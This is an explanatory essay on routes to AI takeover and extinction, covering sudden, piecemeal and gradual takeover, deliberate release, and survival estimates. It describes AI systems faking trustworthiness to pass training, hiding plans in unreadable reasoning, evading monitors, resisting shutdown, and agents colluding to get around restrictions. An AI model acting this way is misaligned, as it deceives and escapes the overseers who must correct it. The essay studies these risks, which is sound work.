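In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI Sable starts a pandemic before it becomes a superintelligence, so the story doesn't depend on godlike abilities from the beginning. The authors deliberately chose a slow version. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page of the book's online supplement, explains that its developer, Galvanic, could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped straight to superintelligence. Elsewhere, the supplement describes the ending as the authors' best guess, given what is physically possible.

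Some of Sable's abilities went beyond those of real systems. For example, Sable reasoned in raw numbers instead of words, which the strongest models of the time did not do, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes on a video version of the story. Developers can't read such reasoning directly to find out what a system is planning. No real AI has managed the later steps of the story.

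Kraus treats the obstacles that Sable overcomes as points where people could stop a real system. Researchers could investigate when an AI starts to reason in a language they can't interpret. Companies could make their models harder to steal, and laboratories could improve their security. Cheap, fast language models could continuously check a more capable system's memory, messages and other output for signs that it is plotting. Each measure would block a step in this story, though a capable AI that failed at one step might look for another way.

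Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, puts the main safeguards earlier. Developers would halt work on a model as it approached a dangerous ability to automate AI research, before it could get around the later defences. They would have to recognise in time that the model was nearing that point, and stop even though their competitors might not.

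### Piecemeal takeover

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano describes a world in which companies and governments already use AI almost everywhere. He thinks failure probably won't come from a single AI taking its creators by surprise.

He argues that a system that seeks influence for its own sake would tend to score well in training, because good scores lead developers to use it. Testing may not remove such systems. If developers give more responsibility to AI that seems trustworthy, an influence-seeking system can best gain influence by seeming trustworthy. People can catch it only while they, or their monitoring tools, can outthink it.

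Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Training changes a system gradually, which gives him some hope that the system will acquire roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to fake one.

At first, influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful. Occasionally one would fail, for example when an automated company took its customers' money and disappeared. If people handled these small failures well, they might never experience a medium-sized one, after which they would pay for a thorough solution. Meanwhile, they would come to depend on automation so heavily that they couldn't recover if much of it failed at once. An influence-seeking system might then gain more from a breakdown than from continuing to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could cause the first failures, and these could set off others.

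The danger depends partly on how similar the systems are. Suppose 1,000 systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a crisis. If they fail independently, about ten will fail, and the chance that 100 or more fail is practically zero. If all 1,000 are copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, there could be a 1% chance that they all fail together.

Humans could also lose control without bloodshed. Christiano imagines military leaders giving an order that their automated forces ignore. Their emergency response might run into the same problem. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, he compared this degree of dependence to handing work to 100 billion employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the workforce could stop anyone who tried to take it back.

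Automated systems have already failed together on a smaller scale. Chin describes the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when one large sell order triggered selling by high-speed trading programs. US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded in less than half an hour. Although automated trading had spread over years, the collapse took only minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped end the crash, but stopping it would have been much harder if the programs had resisted the pause. The agents in the 2026 Hugging Face incident came closer to such resistance when hundreds of them worked together to get around restrictions.

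If AI improved very quickly, Christiano would expect these problems to arise inside one laboratory instead of across the economy. The result would look more like Sable's takeover.

### Gradual disempowerment

Christiano's essay also describes a slower loss of control that begins with people giving AI the wrong goals. AI is good at pursuing goals that people can easily measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but these can differ from what people care about, such as less crime. An automated police force might eventually lower the number of reported crimes by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

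In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of this route. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. That need limits how badly institutions can treat people, but it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

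**The economy.** When Kulveit and colleagues wrote their paper, about 60% of US GDP went to pay for labour, a share that had barely changed in a century, and consumer spending made up about 70% of GDP. People earned money by working, and companies produced what people wanted to buy. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, companies that keep human workers and managers will lose business to those that don't. As less money goes to workers, companies have less reason to produce what people need. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so good wages would not show that people were safe.

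**Culture.** Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed the communities that believed it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss most of what people read could keep such an idea in circulation, and could test new versions of it faster than societies learn to resist them.

Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Human soldiers and police can refuse to attack a crowd, but replacing them with automated forces may remove that check.

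When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to keep it in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits lobbying against limits on AI. Even a sensible remedy may have this effect. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

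Owning shares in AI companies may not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

This is a passive loss of control, so it doesn't depend on AI seeking power. It doesn't require misaligned AI either, because every system could do what its owner asks while people as a whole lose their influence.

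The best evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue, which Kulveit and colleagues argue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. Norway is a partial counterexample. It has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and still taxes its citizens. Norway's case suggests that institutions strengthened in advance might survive.

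Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would restrain it. In these accounts, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas history is full of conflict over new technologies. People also react to what they expect, as when a rumour causes a run on a healthy bank. Fear of losing control to AI could therefore cause major social conflict before AI was capable of taking control.

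Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat resistance, because countries that restrict AI may fall behind those that don't. The disagreement is largely about whether governments can act together, as they sometimes have. Chin recounts that scientists warned in 1974 that industrial chemicals might destroy the ozone layer, and that governments signed an agreement in 1987 to phase them out. But those chemicals had workable substitutes and no country's military strength depended on them, so a country could lose far more by giving up AI workers.

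Kulveit and colleagues propose human oversight of critical decisions, higher taxes on AI revenue, faster and more representative democratic processes, and regular measurement of how much influence people still have. They see limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, because the more profitable the work a rule prevents, the stronger the incentive to evade it.

### Deliberate release

Someone could also give up control of an AI on purpose. A person might remove its safeguards and instruct it to spread and avoid shutdown, out of malice, ideology or curiosity. People could also give up control for ordinary reasons. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes cases in which people choose to put highly capable AI in charge of power grids, financial systems or nuclear command, and then lose control of those systems.

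Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, doubts that safeguards can prevent misuse for long. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion had safeguards, but people quickly found ways around them. Even if the first superintelligence were perfectly safe, other groups could use the same ideas to build one with different safeguards or none. Falling computing costs would let more groups do this. If 50 developers each have an independent 99% chance of preventing misuse for a year, the chance that they all succeed is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

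Misuse can cause a catastrophe without any loss of control over AI. Nielsen is particularly worried about "recipes for ruin", which are cheap and simple ways to cause enormous destruction. Nobody has discovered one, but they may be physically possible. An obedient AI could find one for a person who wanted to use it.

Chin's list of safeguards includes checking who customers are, detecting malicious use and protecting models from theft. Chin cites the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others, as a precedent for deliberate misuse. The attacker had specialist skills and access to sophisticated equipment. Releasing a stolen AI might take much less skill, because the thief would only have to copy and run it. But the first superintelligence would probably need a lot of computing power, which would limit where a thief could run it and make the stolen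 copy easier to find.

### Would a superintelligence win?

In a sudden takeover, one AI acts against everyone else, so this scenario depends most heavily on the claim that the AI would win. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

Speed is one of the AI's main advantages. Kraus accepts that machines could, in principle, think thousands of times faster than people. At 1,000 times human speed, an AI would do a year of human thinking in less than nine hours.

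An AI could also copy itself. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about three times as much computation per word as writing with it does. A developer that has trained a model on 15 trillion words could therefore run copies of it on the same computers and produce about 45 trillion words in the time training took. If a year of one person's work took 100 million words of reasoning, this would equal a year's work by 450,000 people. The real figure could be much higher or lower, but these workers would be available as soon as training ended, while people need about two decades to grow up and get an education.

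Copies may also coordinate better than people do, because they can share everything they have learned and may have the same goals. However, copies working on different tasks might work toward different results. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the agents that saw the group's plans joined in, but some refused.

#### Conquests and coups

Small forces have defeated much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. The Spanish had steel weapons, guns and horses, but tens of thousands of Indigenous allies also fought alongside Cortés, smallpox devastated the population, and Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war. An AI might likewise recruit people and exploit their conflicts instead of defeating everyone itself.

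Famous conquests are a biased sample because people remember the ones that succeeded. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four survived. The conquerors also brought weapons and could live off the land, whereas an AI would initially depend on computers and power stations run by the people it was trying to overthrow.

Chin compares a sudden AI takeover to the military coup in Chile on 11 September 1973. Salvador Allende's party had increased its share of the vote to 44% six months earlier, but he could do little to stop the armed forces from turning against him, and they ruled for 17 years. The comparison fits an AI that already runs important institutions, because the plotters started with the weapons and access they needed. It fits less well for an AI confined to a single data centre.

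#### Experiments, factories and rivals

Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, because even a brilliant plan needs materials, equipment and time. Nielsen describes three barriers to faster science. Some problems may be too hard even for a superintelligence. Others need expensive resources, such as the particle accelerator physicists built to find the Higgs boson. And some answers depend on facts that nobody can work out by thought alone. For example, a perfect theory of physics would not show which of many possible biological systems had evolved in humans.

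Suppose a new weapon would take people ten years to develop, with six years of thinking and four of experiments and construction. If an AI does the thinking 1,000 times faster but everything else takes just as long, the project still takes slightly over four years. In general, if thinking takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

With s = 1,000, the project goes about 2.5 times faster if p = 0.6 and almost 20 times faster if p = 0.95.

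Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would also need fewer experiments, because it would learn more from existing data, use better simulations, and design its technology to work despite remaining uncertainty. Its first experiments would help it build faster laboratories. In the example, halving the time for experiments and construction would shorten the project from four years to two.

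Nielsen's distinction suggests that this answer is most convincing in fields that already have accurate theories. Thinking alone can achieve a lot in those fields, and Nielsen expects a superintelligence to discover many new phenomena in them. Thinking alone is less useful where the answer depends on unknown details of the world, as in much of medicine. The microscopic factories in Sable's story may be physically possible, but nobody knows how many experiments it would take to invent them.

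Other AI systems might also help defend people. Kraus points out that there could be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with each other instead. Kraus thinks even imperfect alignment could prevent widespread collusion. Whether AI agents would defend people therefore depends heavily on how hard alignment is, which the two sides already disagree about.

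The leading system might also have no close rival. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AlphaGo and ChatGPT were each almost alone in their class at release, although competitors weren't far behind. They argue that a small difference in ability can have a large effect, and compare this to a nuclear reaction. If each neutron in a reactor leads to 1.02 more, 1,000 neutrons become about 20 million after 500 generations. If each leads to only 0.98, almost none remain. The comparison shows that such thresholds exist in nature, but it isn't evidence that one lies between the best AI and its closest competitor.

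An AI's chances of taking control would also depend on when it acted. Soon after training, it might have one data centre, few allies and no way to maintain its own power supply. After years of wide use, it might already run factories, laboratories and weapons. If an AI with long-term goals expected to lose, it would have reason to wait, unless it expected people to replace or correct it first. Strong defences could therefore delay a takeover attempt without removing the danger, and a sudden takeover might come only after people had grown dependent on AI over many years.

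### Why advocates don't name one route

Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict a specific route because they expect a superintelligence to find better plans than they can. Nielsen gives further reasons why detailed arguments are hard to make:

- A convincing, detailed plan for human extinction would itself be dangerous to publish.
- A strong enough argument would probably lead people to act, which would make the predicted catastrophe less likely.
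- If a person can describe a route in detail, following it doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

Nielsen recalls an AI investor complaining that people worried about extinction never convincingly describe how things will go wrong. Nielsen understands the frustration but thinks this vagueness is worth preserving.

Critics consider the lack of detail a weakness. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden takeover usually present catastrophe as the default result of building superintelligence and don't explain the physical steps that would lead to it. Kraus says the book leaves three questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

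Nielsen acknowledges that the obstacles to a detailed argument would exist whether or not the danger was real. They are a fair excuse for not publishing a plan but do not make the claim more likely to be true. Critics can reasonably ask for something short of a full plan. Almost any sudden takeover would require an AI to evade monitoring, secure computing power that people can't switch off, and obtain money or help. Developers can test for each of these abilities separately. If an AI failed such tests, that would be evidence against an early takeover. Passing them would make the advocates' claim more credible but would not show that an AI could defeat everyone.

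### How much several routes add to the risk

Advocates also argue that blocking one route would leave others open. Christiano says in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that removing almost any single factor he discusses would still leave some risk. But the risks of several routes don't simply add up, because many of the routes share causes.

The table uses invented figures. Each of four routes has a 10% chance of leading to a loss of control. In the middle row, there is a 20% chance of a shared cause, such as competition so intense that nobody takes precautions. If that cause is present, each route has an independent 50% chance of occurring; otherwise none can occur.

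| Relationship between the routes | Chance of at least one | Chance after people block one route |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34.4% | 27.1% |
| One shared cause | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| All occur in exactly the same circumstances | 10% | 10% |

When routes share a cause, blocking one barely reduces the risk, but removing the cause eliminates it. The total risk also can't exceed 20%, however many routes are added. A long list of routes therefore isn't enough to justify MIRI's high estimates, because its researchers also have to be confident that the shared causes will be present.

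Sudden and piecemeal takeovers overlap the most, since both require AI systems that seek power and that people fail to correct. For someone who already expects one, the other adds relatively little to the overall probability of losing control. Gradual disempowerment and deliberate release add more, because they can happen even if developers learn to give AI the goals they intend. Competition between companies and countries probably makes all four routes more likely, so even these two aren't fully independent of the others.

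Precautions against one route can increase the danger from another. Nielsen thinks that making every superintelligence safe, including those that criminals or hostile governments might build, seems to require all-seeing surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state with such surveillance could suppress protest and stop listening to its citizens. Nielsen suggests that people might be able to watch the authorities in return, but nobody has shown how to make that work on the necessary scale.

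## What would happen to people afterwards

Each of these routes ends with people no longer in control, but they may or may not survive. A superintelligence that had taken power might kill everyone, ignore people or keep them in comfort. In public debate, people often treat losing control and dying as the same event. For example, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists loss of control as one of two broad ways AI could kill everyone.

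### Five outcomes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes. The table adds mass death with survivors, and divides disempowerment by how well people live.

| Outcome | Meaning | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No living member of *Homo sapiens* remains | Yes |
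| Mass death with survivors | A large share of people die, but others live on | Only if the survivors can never recover |
| Collapse of civilisation | People survive but lose the ability to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation | Yes, if the loss is permanent |
| Survival without influence | People live but have no effective say over the course of civilisation | Yes, if the loss is permanent |
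| Survival in good conditions under AI rule | People have no effective say but are safe and prosperous | Disputed, but yes on most accounts if the loss is permanent |

The last column uses definitions of existential catastrophe from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Bostrom's covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) shortens this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions are mainly about the future that people lose, so a bloodless takeover that people could never undo would be an existential catastrophe. A plague that killed nine people in ten would be the worst event in history, but it would not meet either definition if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries.

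Good conditions under AI rule are harder to classify. If an AI kept Earth pleasant for people but used every other star for its own ends, humanity would lose nearly everything it might have achieved. Someone who thinks a comfortable life on one planet is most of what matters could reasonably disagree. Sienicki and Sienicki count the permanent loss of influence as an extreme outcome even if people stay prosperous.

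Some writers use "existential risk" more narrowly, to mean human extinction alone, as Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) do in a risk assessment for the US government. Two forecasters with identical beliefs could therefore give very different figures for it.

### Why an indifferent superintelligence would kill people

The basic argument for extinction concerns an AI that gives no weight to whether people live. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that such an AI would kill everyone for two separate reasons.

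An AI could burn plants and animals for energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The AI would harvest the biosphere as long as that yielded more energy than the harvesting used, even though the Sun has vastly more, because it could use both. If it also surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze.

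Paul Christiano, who disputes much of this in a comment on the essay, thinks that very rapid industrial growth is more likely to kill people by wrecking the climate. A rough calculation shows how quickly this could happen. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI economy doubled its energy use every year, it would match that sunlight in

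log₂(120,000 / 20) ≈ 12.6 years.

If the energy came from a source such as nuclear fusion, waste heat would by then have warmed Earth's surface by roughly 50°C, even without extra warming from water vapour. The heat would kill people even though the AI had never aimed to.

The other reason is that people could be a threat. Having built one superintelligence, they might build a rival to it. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill people than to watch them forever. One reader replied that an established AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using a trivial share of its resources. The threat argument is therefore more convincing for the period just after a takeover, when the AI's hold on power might still be weak.

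Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, agrees in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that everyone would die if AI systems had effectively all the power and no reason to keep people alive. Soares acknowledges that his essay doesn't show that an AI would be completely indifferent. They mostly disagree about how likely an AI is to have some small reason to spare people.

### How little survival would cost

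An AI might spare people for even a small reason, because they need so little. Christiano estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Most of the AI's loss from sparing people would come from delay. Keeping Earth habitable might slow its spread through space by about a month, and in that time the expansion of the universe would carry a few more galaxies out of its reach.

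Greenblatt also estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people alive in shelters would take fewer resources. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take only about a trillionth. An AI that cared only very slightly about people might choose one of these last two options, so people could survive but lose their world or their bodies.

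Sunlight gives a similar figure. With R as Earth's radius and d as its distance from the Sun, the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is

(R / 2d)² = (6,371 km / 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky applies this share to the $170 billion fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault. It comes to about $77, which Arnault would not send to a stranger who asked for it. So an owner won't necessarily give up a share of what they have just because it is small.

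However, the stranger is asking for a gift, whereas people would be asking the AI not to kill them. In the comments on his notes, Greenblatt points out that even people who judge actions mostly by their results probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and says most societies would spend far more than that to protect the environment, or to help aliens if they met any. These examples show that minds can have many weak concerns, but all of the examples are of humans.

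### What it means to care a little

An AI with a weak preference for keeping people alive might not spend even a billionth of its resources on them. One of Greenblatt's readers compares this to shopping for fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

Suppose an AI could reach ten billion galaxies, and sparing people would mean giving up ten of them, a billionth of the total. If every galaxy is worth the same to it, the AI will spare people only if it values their survival more than ten galaxies. But if it reserves a fixed share of its resources for minor concerns such as human survival, a billionth is enough to spare them. Greenblatt finds this second kind of concern fairly natural and notes that people often show it. His critics reply that it is a human quirk, and that there is no particular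 reason to expect reinforcement learning to reproduce it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object that an AI might care about people in the wrong way. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of their book's online supplement, compares such an AI to people who want to preserve nature, many of whom would remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they had enough power. An AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise edit them to suit its other preferences.

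Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many kinds of slight concern for people would turn out badly, and they give examples that they don't intend as predictions. An AI that placed a little value on "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them. The essay *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness depends on many details of how people evolved, so a very different mind would probably develop something people wouldn't recognise as kindness.

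This objection gives more reason to doubt that the future would be good than to doubt that people would survive. Several of the examples are horrible, but people are still alive in them. The objection implies that everyone would die only if nearly all the ways of caring a little about people would lead the AI to kill them or to change them so much that they no longer counted as the same people. Soares expects this kind of distortion. Christiano answers that training seems to produce messy preferences, and that he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care about people at all.

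The Hugging Face incident provides a little evidence for both sides, because ethical training restrained some of OpenAI's agents but not most. Nobody knows whether such restraint would last in a superintelligence that could examine and revise its own preferences.

Another reader asked why, if AI is so likely to have slight concern for people, developers couldn't strengthen that concern until AI was safe. Perhaps they could, but safety would require much more concern than human survival does, since an AI might spend a billionth of its resources on people and still take control of the rest.

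### Trade and caution

An AI that didn't care about people for their own sake might still gain something by sparing them. Most simply, people might have something to sell it. Comparative advantage may give an AI a reason to trade with weaker partners, but it doesn't guarantee them a good price. In Yudkowsky's example, the billionaire Bernard Arnault would not pay $77 for a biscuit, even if it were worth that much to him, because he can buy one for less elsewhere. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that the principle shows who should do which task to maximise output, but not what anyone earns. About 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, although they can trade with richer countries. People could therefore do useful work for an AI and still earn too little to live on.

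An AI might keep people alive because someone else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt suggests that it could eventually meet aliens who value human life and would reward it for having kept people alive. It might also take part in acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate help each other because each expects the other to reason in the same way. Only a small fraction of powerful beings would have to care about people, because keeping people alive would take so few resources.

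An AI might also treat people well out of caution, in case it is being watched. *Message to Any Future AI* proposes telling an AI that it may be living in a simulation designed to test whether it is benevolent. This could work only if the AI took the possibility seriously and could never be sure the test was over.

In his reply to Greenblatt, Soares says that a sale to aliens is too specific an outcome to deserve a high probability. He also thinks most versions of it would involve what people would normally call death. For example, an AI might destroy people's bodies and store records of their brains, and aliens might run altered copies billions of years later. Soares does not claim high confidence that no version of humanity would survive this way, but he thinks these possibilities are too exotic to mention in a basic warning.

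Nobody can test the arguments about aliens or simulations, and they depend on how an AI would reason about beings it has never met. They are a reason not to be extremely confident that humans would go extinct, but they are not a good basis for estimating the chance of survival.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, the chance of human extinction is about 25%, and that on average about half of all living people would die. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

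He counts a takeover only if misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, so gradual disempowerment in which every AI does what its owner asks is not included. Extinction means that every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. Forcibly changing someone into a very different person counts as death, but uploading a person's mind with their informed consent does not. Greenblatt's estimate has three parts:

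| Cause of death | Effect on people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | A 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| An AI that wants to kill people or forcibly change them | An 8% chance that many people die | 4% |

The chances of extinction add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die from all causes together. The average share of people who die is therefore

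0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

The figures for industrial expansion depend mostly on whether AI systems would have a motive to keep people alive and whether that motive would save them. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive, and a 20% chance that such a motive would fail to save people. It might fail because an AI is unwilling to accept even a month's delay, because several AI systems are racing each other and can't agree to slow down, or because an AI never gets round to such a small priority, as often happens in large organisations.

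Before his smaller adjustments, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but gave only a 10–15% chance that AI systems would care even a little. Using 15% instead of 85% gives 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. The same reasoning can therefore lead one person to conclude that people would probably survive the industrial expansion and another to conclude that they would very likely die in it.

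Greenblatt has also revised his estimates. In an earlier comment on Soares's essay, he gave a 50% chance that AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance of complete extinction in those cases, which implies a 33% chance of extinction after a takeover. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%. Changes this large are normal when guessing about something so uncertain, but they show how little evidence there is to base the figures on.

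### Deaths during a takeover

Many people could die before an AI had full control. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI is relatively weak, because it would be harder for a weak AI to take control without killing people. Failed attempts to take control by other AI systems could also kill many people.

Killing people also has disadvantages for the AI. It may need human allies for a while, and an attack could provoke a stronger response. Greenblatt points out that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and thinks the reasons for this would also apply to an AI. Several readers replied that coup leaders want people to rule over, while an AI with enough robots would have no use for people. One added that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AI systems, so it might release a virus as soon as its robots could run the economy.

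A gradual increase in AI's abilities might give people more chances to stop a takeover, but it could also make any takeover bloodier, because the AI would act while people could still fight back.

Christiano thinks a conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die out after an AI takeover. Preserving people's habitat might delay an AI by a few days, which would hardly matter if it had no rivals but could decide who gets most of the universe in a war. Each side might therefore destroy the habitat even if both would prefer to keep it. Soares expects such conflicts to be short or not to happen, because he thinks one AI could easily gain a decisive lead.

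### RAND's three scenarios

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 study by the American research organisation RAND, examines whether an AI could physically kill everyone, but not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered three methods an AI might use.

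**Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. More than 12,000 nuclear warheads exist, but people are too numerous and too spread out for these to kill everyone directly. Even if they exploded over the places with the most fuel to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. They also could not irradiate all of the world's farmland.

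A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 3,000 survivors from a population of 8.2 billion, a disease would have to kill about 99.99996%. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would still have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves, and the team could not rule that out.

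**Geoengineering.** A few hundred megatons of some industrial gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable, whereas ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. These gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report calls using them this way a true extinction threat but says it is unclear how AI would play a key part in it.

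The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed with any of these methods:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The last requirement is hard to meet, because the AI would have to finish its work after killing the people who ran its power stations. An AI could also combine methods, for example by launching nuclear weapons at the survivors of a pandemic. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident.

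### What known technology can rule out

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that people already know. It also argues that RAND studied events in the wrong order, because conquerors rarely begin by killing everyone. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. An AI might take control after killing a similarly small share of people, and could then take as long as it liked to decide what to do with the rest.

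One commenter defended RAND by arguing that it had deliberately chosen a narrow question and that even a superintelligence would have a limited set of tools. On this view, critics who think RAND's list of methods is too short should be able to name another. That is a reasonable request, but failing to meet it is only weak evidence that the list is complete, since a person listing the ways to destroy a city in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons.

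RAND's study therefore gives a minimum for what a superintelligence could do with enough control, but no maximum. If existing gases could make Earth uninhabitable, a superintelligence that controlled enough factories could use them too. But the finding that nuclear weapons probably couldn't kill everyone doesn't apply to weapons that people haven't invented. Physical laws limit what any intelligence can do, but not necessarily in ways that would keep people alive.

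RAND's claim that extinction requires intent is about an AI working in secret in a world that people still run, so it also doesn't apply to the resource argument. An AI that already ruled the world would not need secrecy, and its industry could heat the planet as a side effect. Only two of the four requirements would remain, control of physical systems and the ability to operate without people, and the AI would probably have met both before its industry grew that large.

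The study is most useful for judging a sudden takeover by an AI that isn't far beyond human ability. Such an AI would depend on known technology and human maintainers, so killing everyone would probably be a poor way for it to gain power. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that an argument that humanity would go extinct has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival in remote places would all fail. RAND shows that this is hard to explain for a single disaster. It would be easier to explain if an AI stayed in control for centuries and kept changing the planet.

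### How much weaker the case for extinction is

It can never be more probable that everyone dies than that people lose control or die. The claim that a takeover would kill everyone also needs the extra premise that the AI would either have no effective reason to keep people alive or kill everyone on its way to power. Both this premise and the arguments against it are *argued only*, while real AI systems provide some evidence for the earlier premises about abilities and wrong goals.

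The extra premise greatly affects the estimated chance of extinction. On Greenblatt's figures, that chance would be only 25% even if a takeover were certain. The MIRI leadership's figure of over 90% requires near certainty both that people would lose control and that nobody would survive.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, isn't meant to express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend's life but leave them paralysed. They still consider extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival. The qualification makes the title easier to defend as a warning, but it doesn't answer critics who think survival is quite likely.

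The question matters little to Soares because he cares mainly about what humanity could achieve across the universe. He and Greenblatt agree that a takeover would ruin most of that future even if people survived as "something like zoo animals". Greenblatt also thinks the difference between 25% and 90% of people dying should rarely change what anyone does about the risk.

One of Soares's critics replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about distant galaxies. The critic argued that if survival is reasonably likely, it would be misleading to tell people they will almost certainly die, just as it would be wrong for climate activists to say that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied that his warnings were misleading and doubted that people would keep such narrow priorities after thinking it over.

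The critic is right that the public should hear the two claims separately, but the weaker claim is still alarming for someone who cares only about people alive today. If they thought a misaligned takeover had a 30% chance of happening, Greenblatt's figures would imply about a 15% chance that it would kill them. Showing that an AI couldn't or wouldn't kill everyone would therefore rebut MIRI's prediction of extinction, but not the case for preventing a takeover.

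## Whether the loss could be reversed

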